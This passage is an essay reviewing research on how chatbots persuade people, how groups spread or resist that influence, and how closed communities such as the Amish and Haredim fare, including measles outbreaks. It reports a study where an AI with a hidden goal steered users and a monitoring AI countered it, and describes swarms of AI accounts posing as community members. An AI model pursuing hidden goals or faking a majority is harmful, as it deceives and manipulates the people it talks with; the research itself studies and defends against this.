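People may need to see an AI mislead them before they take the danger seriously. Komissarov (2026) uses McGuire's theory to argue this in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*. Telling students that chatbots invent things is like giving people more reasons for a belief, which McGuire found to be the weaker defence. Komissarov proposes that students instead meet AI's failures in manageable doses, starting with tasks where mistakes do little harm. He expects them to be enthusiastic at first, then disappointed, and finally to judge more precisely when to accept an answer, check it or ask a human expert.

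His evidence comes from a programming course with 57 students, and he describes two cases. One student let an AI design a whole application, which failed during a live demonstration. The student called the experience "humiliating" and afterwards designed the structure without the AI, using it only for individual functions. The other student asked an AI about a statistical method and received a lot of praise, although the method had a basic flaw. That student began asking the AI what was wrong with an idea before asking for its approval.

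The second habit is worth teaching because it takes little effort and makes a chatbot give arguments against the view it has just supported. But the course had no control group, and Komissarov knew the theory when he chose his examples. He says the idea is untested and lists what a test would need, including random assignment, a delayed follow-up, and a check on whether students taught about one kind of failure can recognise another.

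These failures were also easier to notice than persuasion is. The application broke in front of an audience, but someone whose opinion of a strike has moved eight points gets no such signal. A teacher would have to reveal the persuasion afterwards, perhaps by showing students the chatbot's instructions and their own ratings from before and after.

### Practising with a chatbot

Unlike a leaflet or video, a chatbot can answer back, so it might be a good way to practise arguing against misinformation. *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes MindFort, a website built to try this. Its chatbot, Forty, pretends to believe a misconception, such as that daily brushing damages teeth, and pushes the user to find evidence against it.

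The analysis covered 61 people, who each took four lessons on different subjects. They argued with Forty in one lesson, read an essay supporting the truth in another, wrote their own refutations in another, and had no training in the remaining one. Each lesson ended with a persuasive but false essay. Participants rated their certainty of the truth on a 15-point scale before and after reading it.

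Certainty fell by 2.2 points without training, 1.8 after reading, 1.6 after writing and 0.5 after arguing with the chatbot, Forty. Forty did significantly better than no training, but its lead over reading and writing could be chance. To allow for some people being easier to persuade, Szabó and colleagues then subtracted each person's result without training from their other results, and on this measure Forty significantly beat both reading and writing. It is hard to see why the subtraction would matter, because it leaves the gaps between a person's other results unchanged. The difference may come from which results the researchers excluded as outliers. In a further analysis that allowed for differences between people and topics, none of the three kinds of training had a significant benefit.

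Everyone who took a given lesson read the same false essay, which couldn't respond to their objections. MindFort therefore shows, at most, that arguing with a chatbot can prepare someone to resist a fixed text. It didn't test whether this practice helps against another chatbot, whether the benefit lasts beyond the session, or whether participants would also have resisted a true essay that contradicted them.

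### Relying on one AI against another

The chatbot Forty had to both attack the user's belief and help the user defend it, and these roles conflicted. Its helpfulness made the attack less threatening, and one participant complained that it "seemed to change its position". Szabó and colleagues suggest using one chatbot to attack and another to help.

A more serious difficulty is that a good trainer wins the user's trust. Forty praised people's research and treated them as partners, and Szabó and colleagues write that this trust "appeared to lower the user's cognitive defenses". They consider this a strength because it made people more receptive to the lesson. But someone who has just spent ten minutes with a supportive chatbot may also be more receptive to the next one, whose purpose she doesn't know. MindFort didn't measure that effect. As with a community's own chatbot, whoever writes the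 trainer's instructions decides which beliefs it attacks and which it helps people defend.

A second AI can instead monitor the conversation. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions with the help of an AI that sometimes had a hidden goal, such as getting them to hire the weaker of two candidates. The AI achieved its hidden goal 65% of the time. This fell to 30% when another AI read the conversation and privately advised the user about possible manipulation. The adviser was a weaker model than the one it monitored, so a community might not need the best model to run its own adviser.

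The adviser also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision when the first AI was honest. In the hiring task, the adviser too often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the user. Most people trusted the adviser, rating it 3.9 out of 5 on average. Much of the protection seems to come from listening to one AI instead of another, which leaves users dependent on whoever supplies the adviser.

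### Training people one at a time

In all of these experiments, people read the warning or did the training alone, then faced the AI alone. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, criticise research on AI persuasion for treating persuasion as a short-term change inside one person's head. They studied conversations between a chatbot and people who believed conspiracy theories, and resistance was especially important among those most invested in a theory. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." These people already had all the suspicion a warning could give them, and they used it to protect a belief that the chatbot was trying to correct with evidence.

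A trusted person might have noticed the difference between a weak argument and an unwelcome one. Komissarov's course is the only one of these cases in which other people took part. There, a classmate immediately saw the flaw in a student's method that the AI had praised. The student had not discovered it through training.

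## How influence and resistance spread within a group

People in a group can catch one another's mistakes, as that classmate did, but they also pass on what they picked up elsewhere. A member who has never used a chatbot may hear its arguments from a friend who has, and neither will think of this as persuasion by AI. To study how far such arguments spread, researchers have used mathematical models of opinion and experiments on small groups, a few of which included an AI.

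### A model of a congregation

In 1990, Friedkin and Johnsen published a widely used model of how opinions spread. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) explains that they built on an earlier model in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them until they reach a consensus. Friedkin and Johnsen added a pull back towards each person's starting view. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of such models, treats this starting view as private and fixed, while the opinion the person expresses changes.

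Suppose that the 100 members of a church all start with an opinion of 0, meaning that the church's rules for teenagers are about right. An opinion of 1 would mean that the rules are far too strict. Every member uses a chatbot that always argues for 1. Each week, members form a new opinion from the group's average opinion (with a weight of 0.80), their own starting view (0.15) and the chatbot's position (0.05):

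new opinion = 0.80 × group average + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 1

After one week everyone is at 0.05. After two weeks they are at 0.09 (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.05), and each weekly step is smaller than the last. Opinion settles where x = 0.80x + 0.05, which is 0.25. The same answer comes from dividing the chatbot's weight by the combined weight of the chatbot and the starting view, 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.15). The group's weight drops out because members who all agree don't pull one another away from their shared view. Although the chatbot has only one-twentieth of the weight in each member's thinking, it moves the whole church a quarter of the way to its position.

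Now suppose that half of the members don't use the chatbot and give its 0.05 weight to the group instead. Their new opinion is 0.85 times the group average, while the users' is still 0.80 times the average plus 0.05. The new group average is therefore 0.825 times the old one plus 0.025, so the group settles at 0.025 ÷ 0.175, or about 0.14. The table shows this and two other cases.

| Who uses the chatbot | Users settle at | Non-users settle at | Group average |
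|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.25 | – | 0.25 |
| Half the members | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| One member in ten | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Half, and non-users give their starting view a weight of 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

When half of the church uses the chatbot, the members who never use it still move almost half as far as they would have if everyone had used it. Abstaining only partly protects people as long as they keep listening to members who use the chatbot. If they stopped listening, they would stay at 0 while the users drifted to 0.25, but the church would be split.

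The example also suggests that a church watching its members for changes could greatly underestimate the chatbot's influence. The chatbot would have moved the average by 0.14, but a comparison of users with non-users would show a gap of only 0.04 because the non-users had moved too.

In the last row of the table, the non-users are more firmly anchored to their starting view. They move less, and so do the users, who now spend their time with people who have barely changed. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated groups of AI agents that exchanged opinions in ordinary language. Each language model slightly distorted the opinions that passed through it. In groups without anchors, these distortions built up until the agents confidently agreed on a wrong answer. Groups anchored to their first opinions stayed much closer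 to where they should have been.

An anchor holds people to a mistaken view as firmly as to a sound one. If the chatbot in the example were right about the teenagers, the members with the strongest anchors would be the slowest to learn it.

The weights in this example are invented, and real ones would differ between people and subjects. In the eight-week American field experiment, the hidden chatbot's weight must have been close to zero, because basic income hardly ever came up. The model fits the finding that persuasion fades. If everyone in the church stopped using the chatbot and its weight went to the group, opinion would move 15% of the remaining distance back towards 0 each week. But this assumes that starting views never change. A child who grows up in the church will start from whatever the adults believe by then, so starting views can shift over a generation.

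### When AI edits what members say to each other

An AI can also influence a group by rewriting its members' messages. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 disputed subjects while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. All nine still shifted the opinions in the posts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies tended to lean the same way, so a group whose members used different products would not necessarily avoid the problem.

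Tsirtsis and colleagues added a biased AI editor to the Friedkin-Johnsen model of opinion change, treating it as an "invisible neighbor" that influences everybody and whose opinion stays fixed. They ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, assuming that some users ran all their posts through the AI. Its bias built up as users responded to edited posts and then had their own responses edited. When 60% of users adopted the tool, average opinion moved up to 8.9 times as far as it would have after a single round of editing. The shift was smaller when users held on to their starting views, and largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

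In the church example, an AI editor would have the same overall effect as an AI adviser. If a writing tool pulled every message about 6% of the way towards 1, and members gave those messages a weight of 0.85, the group would again settle at 0.25. If only half of the members used the tool, the average would again be 0.14. Unlike in the adviser case, however, the non-users would also be at 0.14, because they would read the same mixture of edited and unedited messages as everyone else, even though their own messages were unedited.

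Whoever instructs an AI may be able to choose the direction of its influence. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited a feature on X that asks the AI model Grok to explain a post. They collected 1,170 claims Grok made in response to 78 posts on abortion, half on each side. For posts in favour of abortion rights, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For posts against abortion, most claims supported the post and only 4% opposed it. The researchers traced this imbalance to one of four guidelines in X's instructions, which asked for insights that challenged "mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, they could no longer detect a bias.

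The editing and the audit used real AI models, but the spread of opinion was simulated. Nobody has yet measured opinion drift caused by a shared writing tool in a real community. A parish newsletter or a teachers' mailing list would be a good place to measure it, since one person's tool can edit what everyone reads.

### Whether resistance spreads

Resistance to persuasion might also spread between people. Compton and Pfau argued in 2009 that inoculation could protect people who had never received it, because recipients would talk about it with others. Some who feel their view is under threat look to friends for reassurance, and others use their new counterarguments to try to persuade their friends. Researchers call these conversations post-inoculation talk.

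There is some evidence that talking about a subject helps inoculated people resist persuasion, possibly because saying a counterargument aloud is good practice for using it. *Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents* summarises a study by Ivanov and colleagues in which inoculated people talked about the subject more than a control group did, and this talk statistically accounted for some of their greater resistance later.

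It is much less clear whether the friend who listens becomes more resistant. Compton, one of the originators of the idea, writes in *The underdeveloped population dimensions of inoculation theory in public health* (2026) that researchers have mostly counted conversations and measured the effect on the person who started them. He adds that researchers can balance an argument and its refutation in the original lesson, but lose that control once trainees repeat it. A trainee might remember a striking false claim, forget what was wrong with it, and pass on only the claim.

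*Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks* (Pilditch, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) simulated what would happen if training did spread. It ran each version of the simulation 100 times, with 1,000 simulated citizens over 25 rounds. The citizens began with beliefs scattered around the truth. They heard from broadcasters, some honest and some biased, and read one another's posts. They ignored sources that seemed too far from their own beliefs to be credible, rejected messages in which they noticed signs of manipulation, and cut ties to people they no longer found credible.

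Training made citizens more likely to notice those signs, but it began to wear off after two rounds. Each trained citizen had roughly a 5% chance per round of passing the training on to all of their contacts. In one version, 60% of the citizens received training at the start. In another, 20% received it at the start, 20% in the fifth round and 20% in the tenth.

Both training schedules eventually left the population about equally alert, because sharing made up for forgetting. But the biased broadcaster won over fewer citizens when all the training came at the start. Citizens grew confident in their beliefs early and then stopped looking for new information, so those trained in the tenth round had often made up their minds by then. For a school or congregation, this suggests teaching people about AI persuasion before they start using chatbots rather than after the first complaint.

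Pilditch and colleagues also found that trained citizens rejected few true messages, but the simulation's design partly guaranteed this result. A message carried more signs of manipulation the further it was from what the average citizen believed, and the average citizen started out believing the truth. An honest broadcaster therefore had little to say that would look suspicious. If the average citizen had started out wrong, an honest outsider's corrections would have looked manipulative, and training would have made citizens more likely to reject them.

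The simulation also assumed that second-hand training works as well as the original, but Compton says nobody knows whether it does. The simulated biased broadcaster behaved like a crude propagandist, so the simulation is of little use for understanding a chatbot that argues calmly with facts.

### When discussion improves judgement

Members can also help each other by reasoning together, without any training. A well-known puzzle, the Wason selection task, shows how. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

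In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." Few people solve it alone, but groups that discuss it do so much more often. Once one member explains that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, the others can see for themselves why that card must be turned over.

*Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) summarises a theory by the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber that people reason mainly to defend their beliefs to others and to judge what others tell them. According to the theory, someone thinking alone collects reasons for what she already believes. In a group whose members disagree but all want the truth, this bias becomes a useful division of labour, because each person makes the best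 case for one side and the others look for its weaknesses. When everyone agrees from the start, the weaknesses go unnoticed.

Questions of doctrine or policy are harder than the card puzzle because nobody can check the answer by turning over a card. A member who is right about the rules for teenagers may be unable to prove it, so it matters more whose opinions the group respects.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola tested this in an experiment that forms a chapter of Becker's dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018). People estimated quantities, such as the number of gumballs in a jar, and then revised their estimates after seeing other people's. In some groups everyone was connected to the same number of people, while in others one or more central members had far more influence than the rest. A control group revised its estimates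 without seeing anyone else's.

In the groups with equal connections, discussion made the average answer more accurate. Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without ‘Opinion Leaders’* (2017) explains that this contradicted the common belief that a crowd is wise only if its members don't talk to each other. In the centralised groups, accuracy depended only on how accurate the central people were.

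Groups whose members have equal influence probably improve because people with good estimates tend to change them less. For example, three people might guess that a jar of 100 gumballs holds 90, 110 and 190, which averages 130. If the two who are nearly right move a tenth of the way to the average and the third moves halfway, their new guesses are 94, 112 and 160, and the average falls to 122. This works without anyone knowing who is right, as long as the people who hold firm are the accurate ones. A chatbot could disrupt it by making a badly informed member confident enough to hold firm.

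Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four sets of experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of central members on a group's accuracy also depends on how the first guesses are distributed. For example, when most people guess much too low and a few guess very high, giving some people more influence than others can bring the group closer to the truth.

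Equal influence is also hard to achieve. According to *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020), an informal discussion works much like a centralised network because talkative or persuasive people gain far more influence than others. Religious communities often have a central person by design, such as a bishop who sets the agenda or a rabbi whose rulings everyone follows.

In the church model, one central person can shift the whole group. Suppose members give their minister a weight of 0.40, the group 0.45 and their own starting view 0.15, and only the minister uses the chatbot, with the same weights as the users in the earlier example. The members settle at about 0.09. In a church of 100 equals, 29 people would have to use the chatbot to move the average that far, and a single user would move it by only 0.003. A minister's influence is a particular worry for the Amish, whose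 ministers have sometimes been early users of new technology.

A central person who refuses to change their mind has the opposite effect. If all the members use the chatbot but give a weight of 0.40 to a minister who stays at 0, they settle at 0.08 instead of 0.25. A rabbi who never consults AI could therefore protect a whole community's beliefs, even from members who secretly consult it. But if he changed his mind after talking to a chatbot, little would stop the community from following him.

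### Conformity and like-minded groups

In Becker's experiment, nobody had anything to lose by disagreeing. In a real community, people may go along with others because they think the others know better or because they feel uncomfortable opposing them, two reasons that *A normative theory of luck* sets out. Either way, the opinions they express become less varied, and the group loses access to information its members still have. For example, some Amish members affirm the Ordnung despite their doubts.

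Like-minded groups are also prone to group polarisation: when people who already lean one way discuss a question, they often end up with a more extreme version of their original view. The Friedkin-Johnsen model can't produce this result because it averages opinions, and an average is never more extreme than the most extreme opinion in it. Real discussions can, because people exchange reasons as well as positions. If ten parents are mildly suspicious of a school's new software, each for a different reason, then after an hour of discussion they have all heard ten reasons to be suspicious.

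A chatbot could add to the supply of arguments. If each parent had asked one for the case against the software, they might each arrive with 30 reasons, many of them the same, and take the overlap as a sign that they had all reached the same conclusion independently.

### An AI in the meeting

Some groups might openly include an AI in their discussions. It could draw out quiet members, summarise the arguments or argue the other side. But de Jong and colleagues cite earlier work in which people conformed to a smaller majority if it included a language model. They also warn that AI models sound confident even when they are wrong.

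In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested AI as a discussion facilitator. They asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide real money among charities after a five-minute written discussion. In some discussions, an AI either summarised what people had said or asked for reasons when they seemed to agree too quickly. The AI did not significantly increase agreement, although most groups already agreed so closely that there was little room for an increase.

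Both AIs influenced where the money went. In groups with the questioning AI, people gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than in groups with no AI, and the summarising AI lowered the share by 3.8 points. Nobody had instructed either AI to do this. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the AI repeated unusual proposals in its summaries, which made one person's stray suggestion sound like a serious option. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the exact figures.

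Participants preferred having the AI, and many said it had made sure everyone was heard, but the transcripts show that people's shares of the conversation were about as unequal as without it. In the first of the two studies, one model wrote an average of 579 words per discussion, while the three humans together wrote about 100. An AI chair that talks that much is a central member in Becker's sense, and a group that judged it by how fair the meeting felt would probably keep using it.

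It may be safer to use AI before a group discussion. For an October 2026 experiment reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,173 Americans to discuss one of three disputed policies, such as police use of live facial recognition, in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral, which asked what they thought, what they actually knew and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

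The groups that had talked to the chatbot had better discussions, scoring 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the typical video group. Discussions scored higher when people gave reasons, respected counterarguments and looked for common ground. Writing alone did not detectably improve the discussions, and it left people with more extreme opinions than the video did.

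Almost all of the benefit came in groups whose members disagreed. When everyone leaned the same way, nobody held the opposing view that the chatbot had prepared people to hear, and it made no detectable difference. Discussions in these groups were also worse in general.

The chatbot doesn't seem to have pushed people in a particular direction. People who used it changed their minds more than the others before the discussion and less during it, and the total change was about the same in all three conditions. The study measured how well people argued, but not whether they reached better decisions. The same Google model guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so its scores may have favoured a style that its own questions encouraged. Li and colleagues did check the scores against another model and against human ratings of 108 messages. The result applies only to a chatbot with neutral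 instructions.

De Jong and colleagues propose a longer preparation, in which people first form an opinion without AI, then use it to put their arguments more clearly, and then ask it for objections before meeting the group. They haven't tested this. Starting without AI makes sense, because people who all begin with the same chatbot may bring the same ideas to the meeting. The second step looks riskier, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found that the models they studied changed people's opinions while supposedly only improving their writing. A group could leave that step out.

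AI could also express dissent for people who are afraid to. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 Koreans into groups of four to make a pretend business decision. Three people in each group played seniors. The fourth played a junior, who had different goals from the seniors and believed they would decide on a bonus. In some discussions, an AI regularly raised its own objections. In others, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own ideas.

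| Junior's rating (1 to 7) | No AI | AI raises objections | AI also passes on the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall experience | 3.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

The juniors liked having an AI that disagreed with the seniors, because they no longer stood out as the only ones with doubts. Having the AI speak for them made things worse, as they watched the seniors ignore their ideas. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Only 12 juniors tried each version, so the exact ratings are uncertain. The groups' final decisions still matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. An AI objector can make a meeting feel more open without giving the weaker members more power. A bishop or headteacher who wants to hear dissent would do better to promise that nobody will suffer for it.

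### Fake members

An outsider can also influence a group by adding members to it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of swarms, meaning many AI-run accounts that work together with little human supervision. These accounts could join a community, imitate its members and make a view seem widely shared. Older automated accounts are easy to spot because they repeat the same message. Accounts in a swarm could each have a different personality and history, argue with one another over details, and adapt when an argument fails.

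A few fake members could have a large effect. Suppose nobody in the church uses a chatbot, but its discussions take place online and ten fake members join the 100 real ones. The fake members always argue for 1, and the real members give a weight of 0.85 to the average view of all 110 accounts and 0.15 to their own starting view. The real members settle at 0.34, further than they moved when they all used the chatbot. This is because they discount the opinion of a chatbot they know to be one, but give a fake member's opinion as much weight as a real member's.

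Fake accounts that pose as a majority exploit two reasons people conform, which are wanting to be right and wanting to be accepted. Members may treat agreement among ten accounts as good evidence for a view, as it would be if ten people had reached it independently. If one operator runs all ten, their agreement is no better evidence than one person saying the same thing ten times. Members who privately disagree may also keep quiet because they believe they are outnumbered. Their silence makes the fake majority look larger, and members who come to agree with it add real support.

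Inoculation is poorly suited to swarms, because every message could be polite and accurate while the swarm deceives readers about who is speaking and how many speakers there are. Moderators would have to look for patterns across accounts, which is probably hard, since AI accounts posted on r/changemyview for four months. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines influence campaigns in Mali and Ethiopia, recommends looking for signs such as persistence, coordination and a division of tasks between accounts. It describes fully developed swarms as still emerging, so communities probably have some time to prepare.

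The simplest protection is to have important decisions made by people who have met. An Amish district would immediately notice ten new members. An online group could let anyone join a discussion but give a vote only to people existing members know in person, though this would deny a vote to some honest newcomers and people who need to stay anonymous.

### The order of a decision

The evidence on groups favours having people judge a question alone before they discuss it. If the members of a teachers' union are deciding whether to support AI marking, for example, they could each write down a view and a reason before consulting a chatbot or a colleague. This keeps their opinions varied, which helps the discussion improve on what each person thought alone. The discussion should still follow, because writing on their own made people more extreme in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

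The discussion that follows works best among people who disagree. The union could use the written views to form small groups with both sides in each, and rotate the members so that arguments spread without all passing through one person. If all the teachers in a group favour AI marking, the union would have to invite an opponent from outside, because a chatbot's questions and the members' good intentions did not make up for a missing side. Anyone who used AI to prepare could say so, which would help the others notice when several people's arguments came from the same source.

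No single person or program should then summarize the discussion for everyone. The union's president could speak last, and several members could write separate summaries. A secret ballot would protect members who still disagreed with their colleagues.

A community that mainly wants to preserve its beliefs might reasonably prefer a trusted leader who never changes his mind, because the model suggests this works. The union's procedure is slower and may lead members to adopt an outsider's view. But it would leave a dated record of members' opinions from before the discussion. Repeating it every year could show whether the opinions of chatbot users and non-users were shifting in the same direction, which a comparison between the two groups would miss.

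## What closed communities pay for their independence

A community can protect its beliefs from outside persuaders by following one steadfast leader or by keeping chatbots out altogether, but this protection has drawbacks for its members and sometimes for their neighbours. The Amish and the Haredim closed themselves off long before chatbots existed, so most of the evidence on these drawbacks doesn't involve AI. It is still relevant to any group considering the same methods against AI.

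### Fewer choices for members

Ems admires how the Amish handle technology but warns against seeing their society as a utopia. Children get relatively little formal education, medicine is limited, and communities strictly enforce gender roles. Amish children usually finish school after eighth grade, at about 14, so a young woman who leaves the community and wants to be a nurse has years of schooling to make up. In September 2026, Anabaptist World profiled former Amish who had become surgeons and physicists, and it credited their upbringing with some of their success. Because the profile was about people who succeeded, readers can't tell from it how many others tried and gave up.

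Most Haredi schools in Israel skip core subjects such as English, science and mathematics, which leaves graduates with few job options, according to Religion News Service. The phone rules also hurt women in violent homes, because kosher phones could not reach the support centres. Shlomit, a 38-year-old mother of eight, said the rabbis didn't want to admit that there was violence in the community. She accepted most of their decisions but knew that many women kept a second phone.

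### Malki's story

Malki, the young woman who told Spiriton that she could not imagine having left her Hasidic community without AI, is 21 and comes from Ramat Gan, near Tel Aviv. She grew up believing that the outside world was all heresy, hedonism and drugs, with "no normal people" in it. When she started thinking about leaving, she wrote her thoughts down for herself. She didn't dare contact the organisations that help people leave, because she had always heard that they were monsters.

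She began using AI when her parents were trying to marry her off quickly. At first she asked about daily life. Later she asked how people are affected by never touching anyone of the opposite sex or by growing up in a large family, what jobs she might do, and how to tell her parents she was leaving. "AI gave me an unrestricted platform on which to think," she said. In the community she came from, a question had only one answer, and she had been able to try out others only in her head.

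To the rabbis, this is exactly the harm they predicted. Rational persuasion differs from manipulation in that it works through a person's own reasoning, and by that test Malki's case looks different. She already had doubts when she started using a chatbot, she chose the questions, and she had time to think about the answers. Nothing in her account suggests that anyone had instructed the AI to get her to leave the community.

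That doesn't make the AI neutral. In one exchange that Spiriton published, a user wrote that leaving would hurt everyone around them. The AI agreed that it probably would, and added, "But you also deserve to live your truth." That is a moral opinion about how to weigh a person's wishes against their family's, and plenty of secular parents would reject it as firmly as a rabbi would. A useful test would be to have a secular student tell the same chatbot that she wants to join a strict Hasidic group against her parents' wishes. If it encouraged her too, that would suggest its answers support whatever the user wants, whereas urging her to think again would suggest they favor some ways of living over others.

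Malki clearly gained independence, and her community lost some of its own. Whether this was a harm depends on which of her beliefs changed. The belief that there are no normal people outside the community is false, and a community has no good claim to keep a member by means of it. An AI's encouragement deserves more suspicion when the question is whether to live a strictly religious life, because there is no simple fact for it to correct. Malki's account seems to include some of both. She is also glad she left, and a journalist might find it harder to locate someone who left on a chatbot's encouragement and regretted it.

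### Bubbles and echo chambers

Malki had internet access before she used AI, but "it wasn't the same thing". A distinction in the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) helps to explain why. An epistemic bubble is a group that doesn't hear some relevant voices, often by accident. An echo chamber is a group whose members have learned to distrust outside voices. Information can burst a bubble because the people in it have no reason to reject what they hear. Members of an echo chamber already regard the source of that information as ignorant or malicious.

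Nguyen adds that an echo chamber can grow stronger through contact with its critics. If a leader has told his followers that outsiders will attack them, they take each attack as evidence that he was right. This works much like inoculation, except that followers learn to distrust certain people whatever they say, instead of learning to spot a tactic such as the false dilemma in anyone's arguments, including their teacher's. Nguyen thinks members of echo chambers may reason carefully from what trusted people have told them, so teaching them to reason better may not help.

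Malki's community seems to have been an echo chamber about the outside world. She had learned to distrust the organisations for people who leave, but chatbots were too new for her to have been taught the same about them. Haredi rabbis have since been teaching people to distrust chatbots too.

The Amish are harder to classify. They sell furniture to outsiders and ride in outsiders' cars, and much of what they don't know is simply news that never reaches them. An Amish baby in Pennsylvania who had been infected with measles died in August 2026. His parents did not know that his death was a national story until a reporter came to the house.

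### Measles

In September 2018 an unvaccinated child brought measles home to New York City from Israel. *Consequences of Undervaccination* (2020) counts 649 confirmed cases by the following July, 93.4% of them in the Orthodox Jewish community. Twenty patients needed intensive care, and the response cost the city's health department $8.4 million. The US CDC found another 242 cases in the rest of New York State by the end of April 2019, again mainly among Orthodox Jews.

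*Barriers and enablers to vaccination in the ultra-orthodox Jewish population* (Jacobson, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 studies from four countries and concluded that the barriers were mainly logistical. Mothers with several small children, and often a job as well, had trouble getting to clinics with awkward opening hours. Most rabbis supported vaccination, and parents who refused it generally knew they were going against rabbinic advice. Misinformation spreading among people who trust only each other therefore seems to be at most part of the explanation.

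Closure did contribute in other ways. *National Update on Measles Cases and Outbreaks* attributes the length of the New York outbreaks to pockets of low vaccination, repeated infections from abroad, and the density and "closed social nature" of the community. A virus spreads fast among people who mostly mix with one another, whatever they believe. Some parents in the studies that Jacobson and colleagues reviewed relied on rumours instead of official information. Others mistakenly thought that living apart from society protected them from infection.

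Misinformation also played some part. The US health department said in 2019 that it was a significant factor, and that some organisations were deliberately targeting these communities. *A Free People, Controlled Only by God* (Kasstan, 2021) describes how the claims reached them. In November 2019, Kasstan went to an event in a Jerusalem hotel that American Orthodox Jews had organised for others like themselves. Men and women sat separately, and boys whom the host introduced as injured by vaccines sang a prayer for healing. Visitors received a vaccine "safety handbook" by an American group that describes itself as run by and for Orthodox Jews. But most people had come to hear Del Bigtree, an American campaigner against vaccination, and another speaker was a Christian doctor. According to Kasstan, Christian activists recast ordinary worries about side effects as a question of whether God or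 the state governs the body.

These ideas came from outside and spread through members' trust in the insiders who hosted them. That should worry a community that relies on distrust of strangers to protect it from AI. A persuader who can find one respected sponsor benefits from everyone's trust in that sponsor. Kasstan's paper can't show how many people the campaign persuaded, because it focuses on parents who had already refused some or all vaccines.

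A later outbreak in Jerusalem was much deadlier. *Pediatric Deaths during Measles Outbreak, Jerusalem, Israel, 2025–2026* (Mor, Shoob and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,289 cases and the deaths of 11 children, all from six mostly ultra-Orthodox neighbourhoods. Only about 55% of young children there had received a first dose of vaccine. A dose protects about 95% of those who get it, so roughly 52% of these children were protected (0.55 × 0.95). Among Arab children in East Jerusalem, coverage was 99.4%.

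How families sought care after their children fell ill may be the clearest evidence from these outbreaks that trust in insiders can do damage. Half of the children reached the emergency department eight days or more after their first symptoms, and six were dead on arrival. Some parents said that when their child got worse, they first consulted community members known for their medical background, such as former orderlies and midwives. These mediators checked the children's oxygen levels, and some suggested vitamin A or gave fluids through a drip. Mor and colleagues think these consultations might explain the delays, but they didn't compare these families with families whose children survived, so this remains a reasonable suspicion.

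Closure also cannot explain why vaccination coverage fell, because the ultra-Orthodox neighbourhoods were already closed in 2019. First-dose coverage in Jerusalem as a whole dropped from 94.7% that year to 78.3% in 2024. Mor and colleagues point to resentment of the government's COVID-19 measures. They also point to signs that people were becoming less obedient to rabbis and, if so, more obedience might have saved lives.

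### The deaths in Lancaster County

The outbreak in Pennsylvania began to make national news in August 2026, when the state announced its first two deaths, both Amish infants in Lancaster County. People disputed the causes from the start, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, suggested that the deaths might have been made up.

Anabaptist World's *Two Amish infants die in Pennsylvania measles-associated cases* reports the county coroner's finding that a boy who died shortly after birth on 14 August had tested positive for measles. The coroner attributed the death to a ruptured or torn spleen, though the death certificate listed measles. The two can be compatible. Paul Offit, a vaccine expert quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Pennsylvania's measles deaths announcement sparks doubts, conflict with RFK* (2026), wrote that measles before birth can enlarge the spleen and thin its covering,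 so the boy's spleen probably burst during delivery. The other infant, a six-week-old girl, had a genetic brain disorder that usually kills children within about six months. The coroner confirmed in September that she had died from measles.

Neither child was old enough for the measles vaccine, so both depended on the immunity of the people around them. A year earlier, the state had estimated that about 25% of the county's Amish were vaccinated against measles. In the boy's family, which had 13 older children, only the father was vaccinated.

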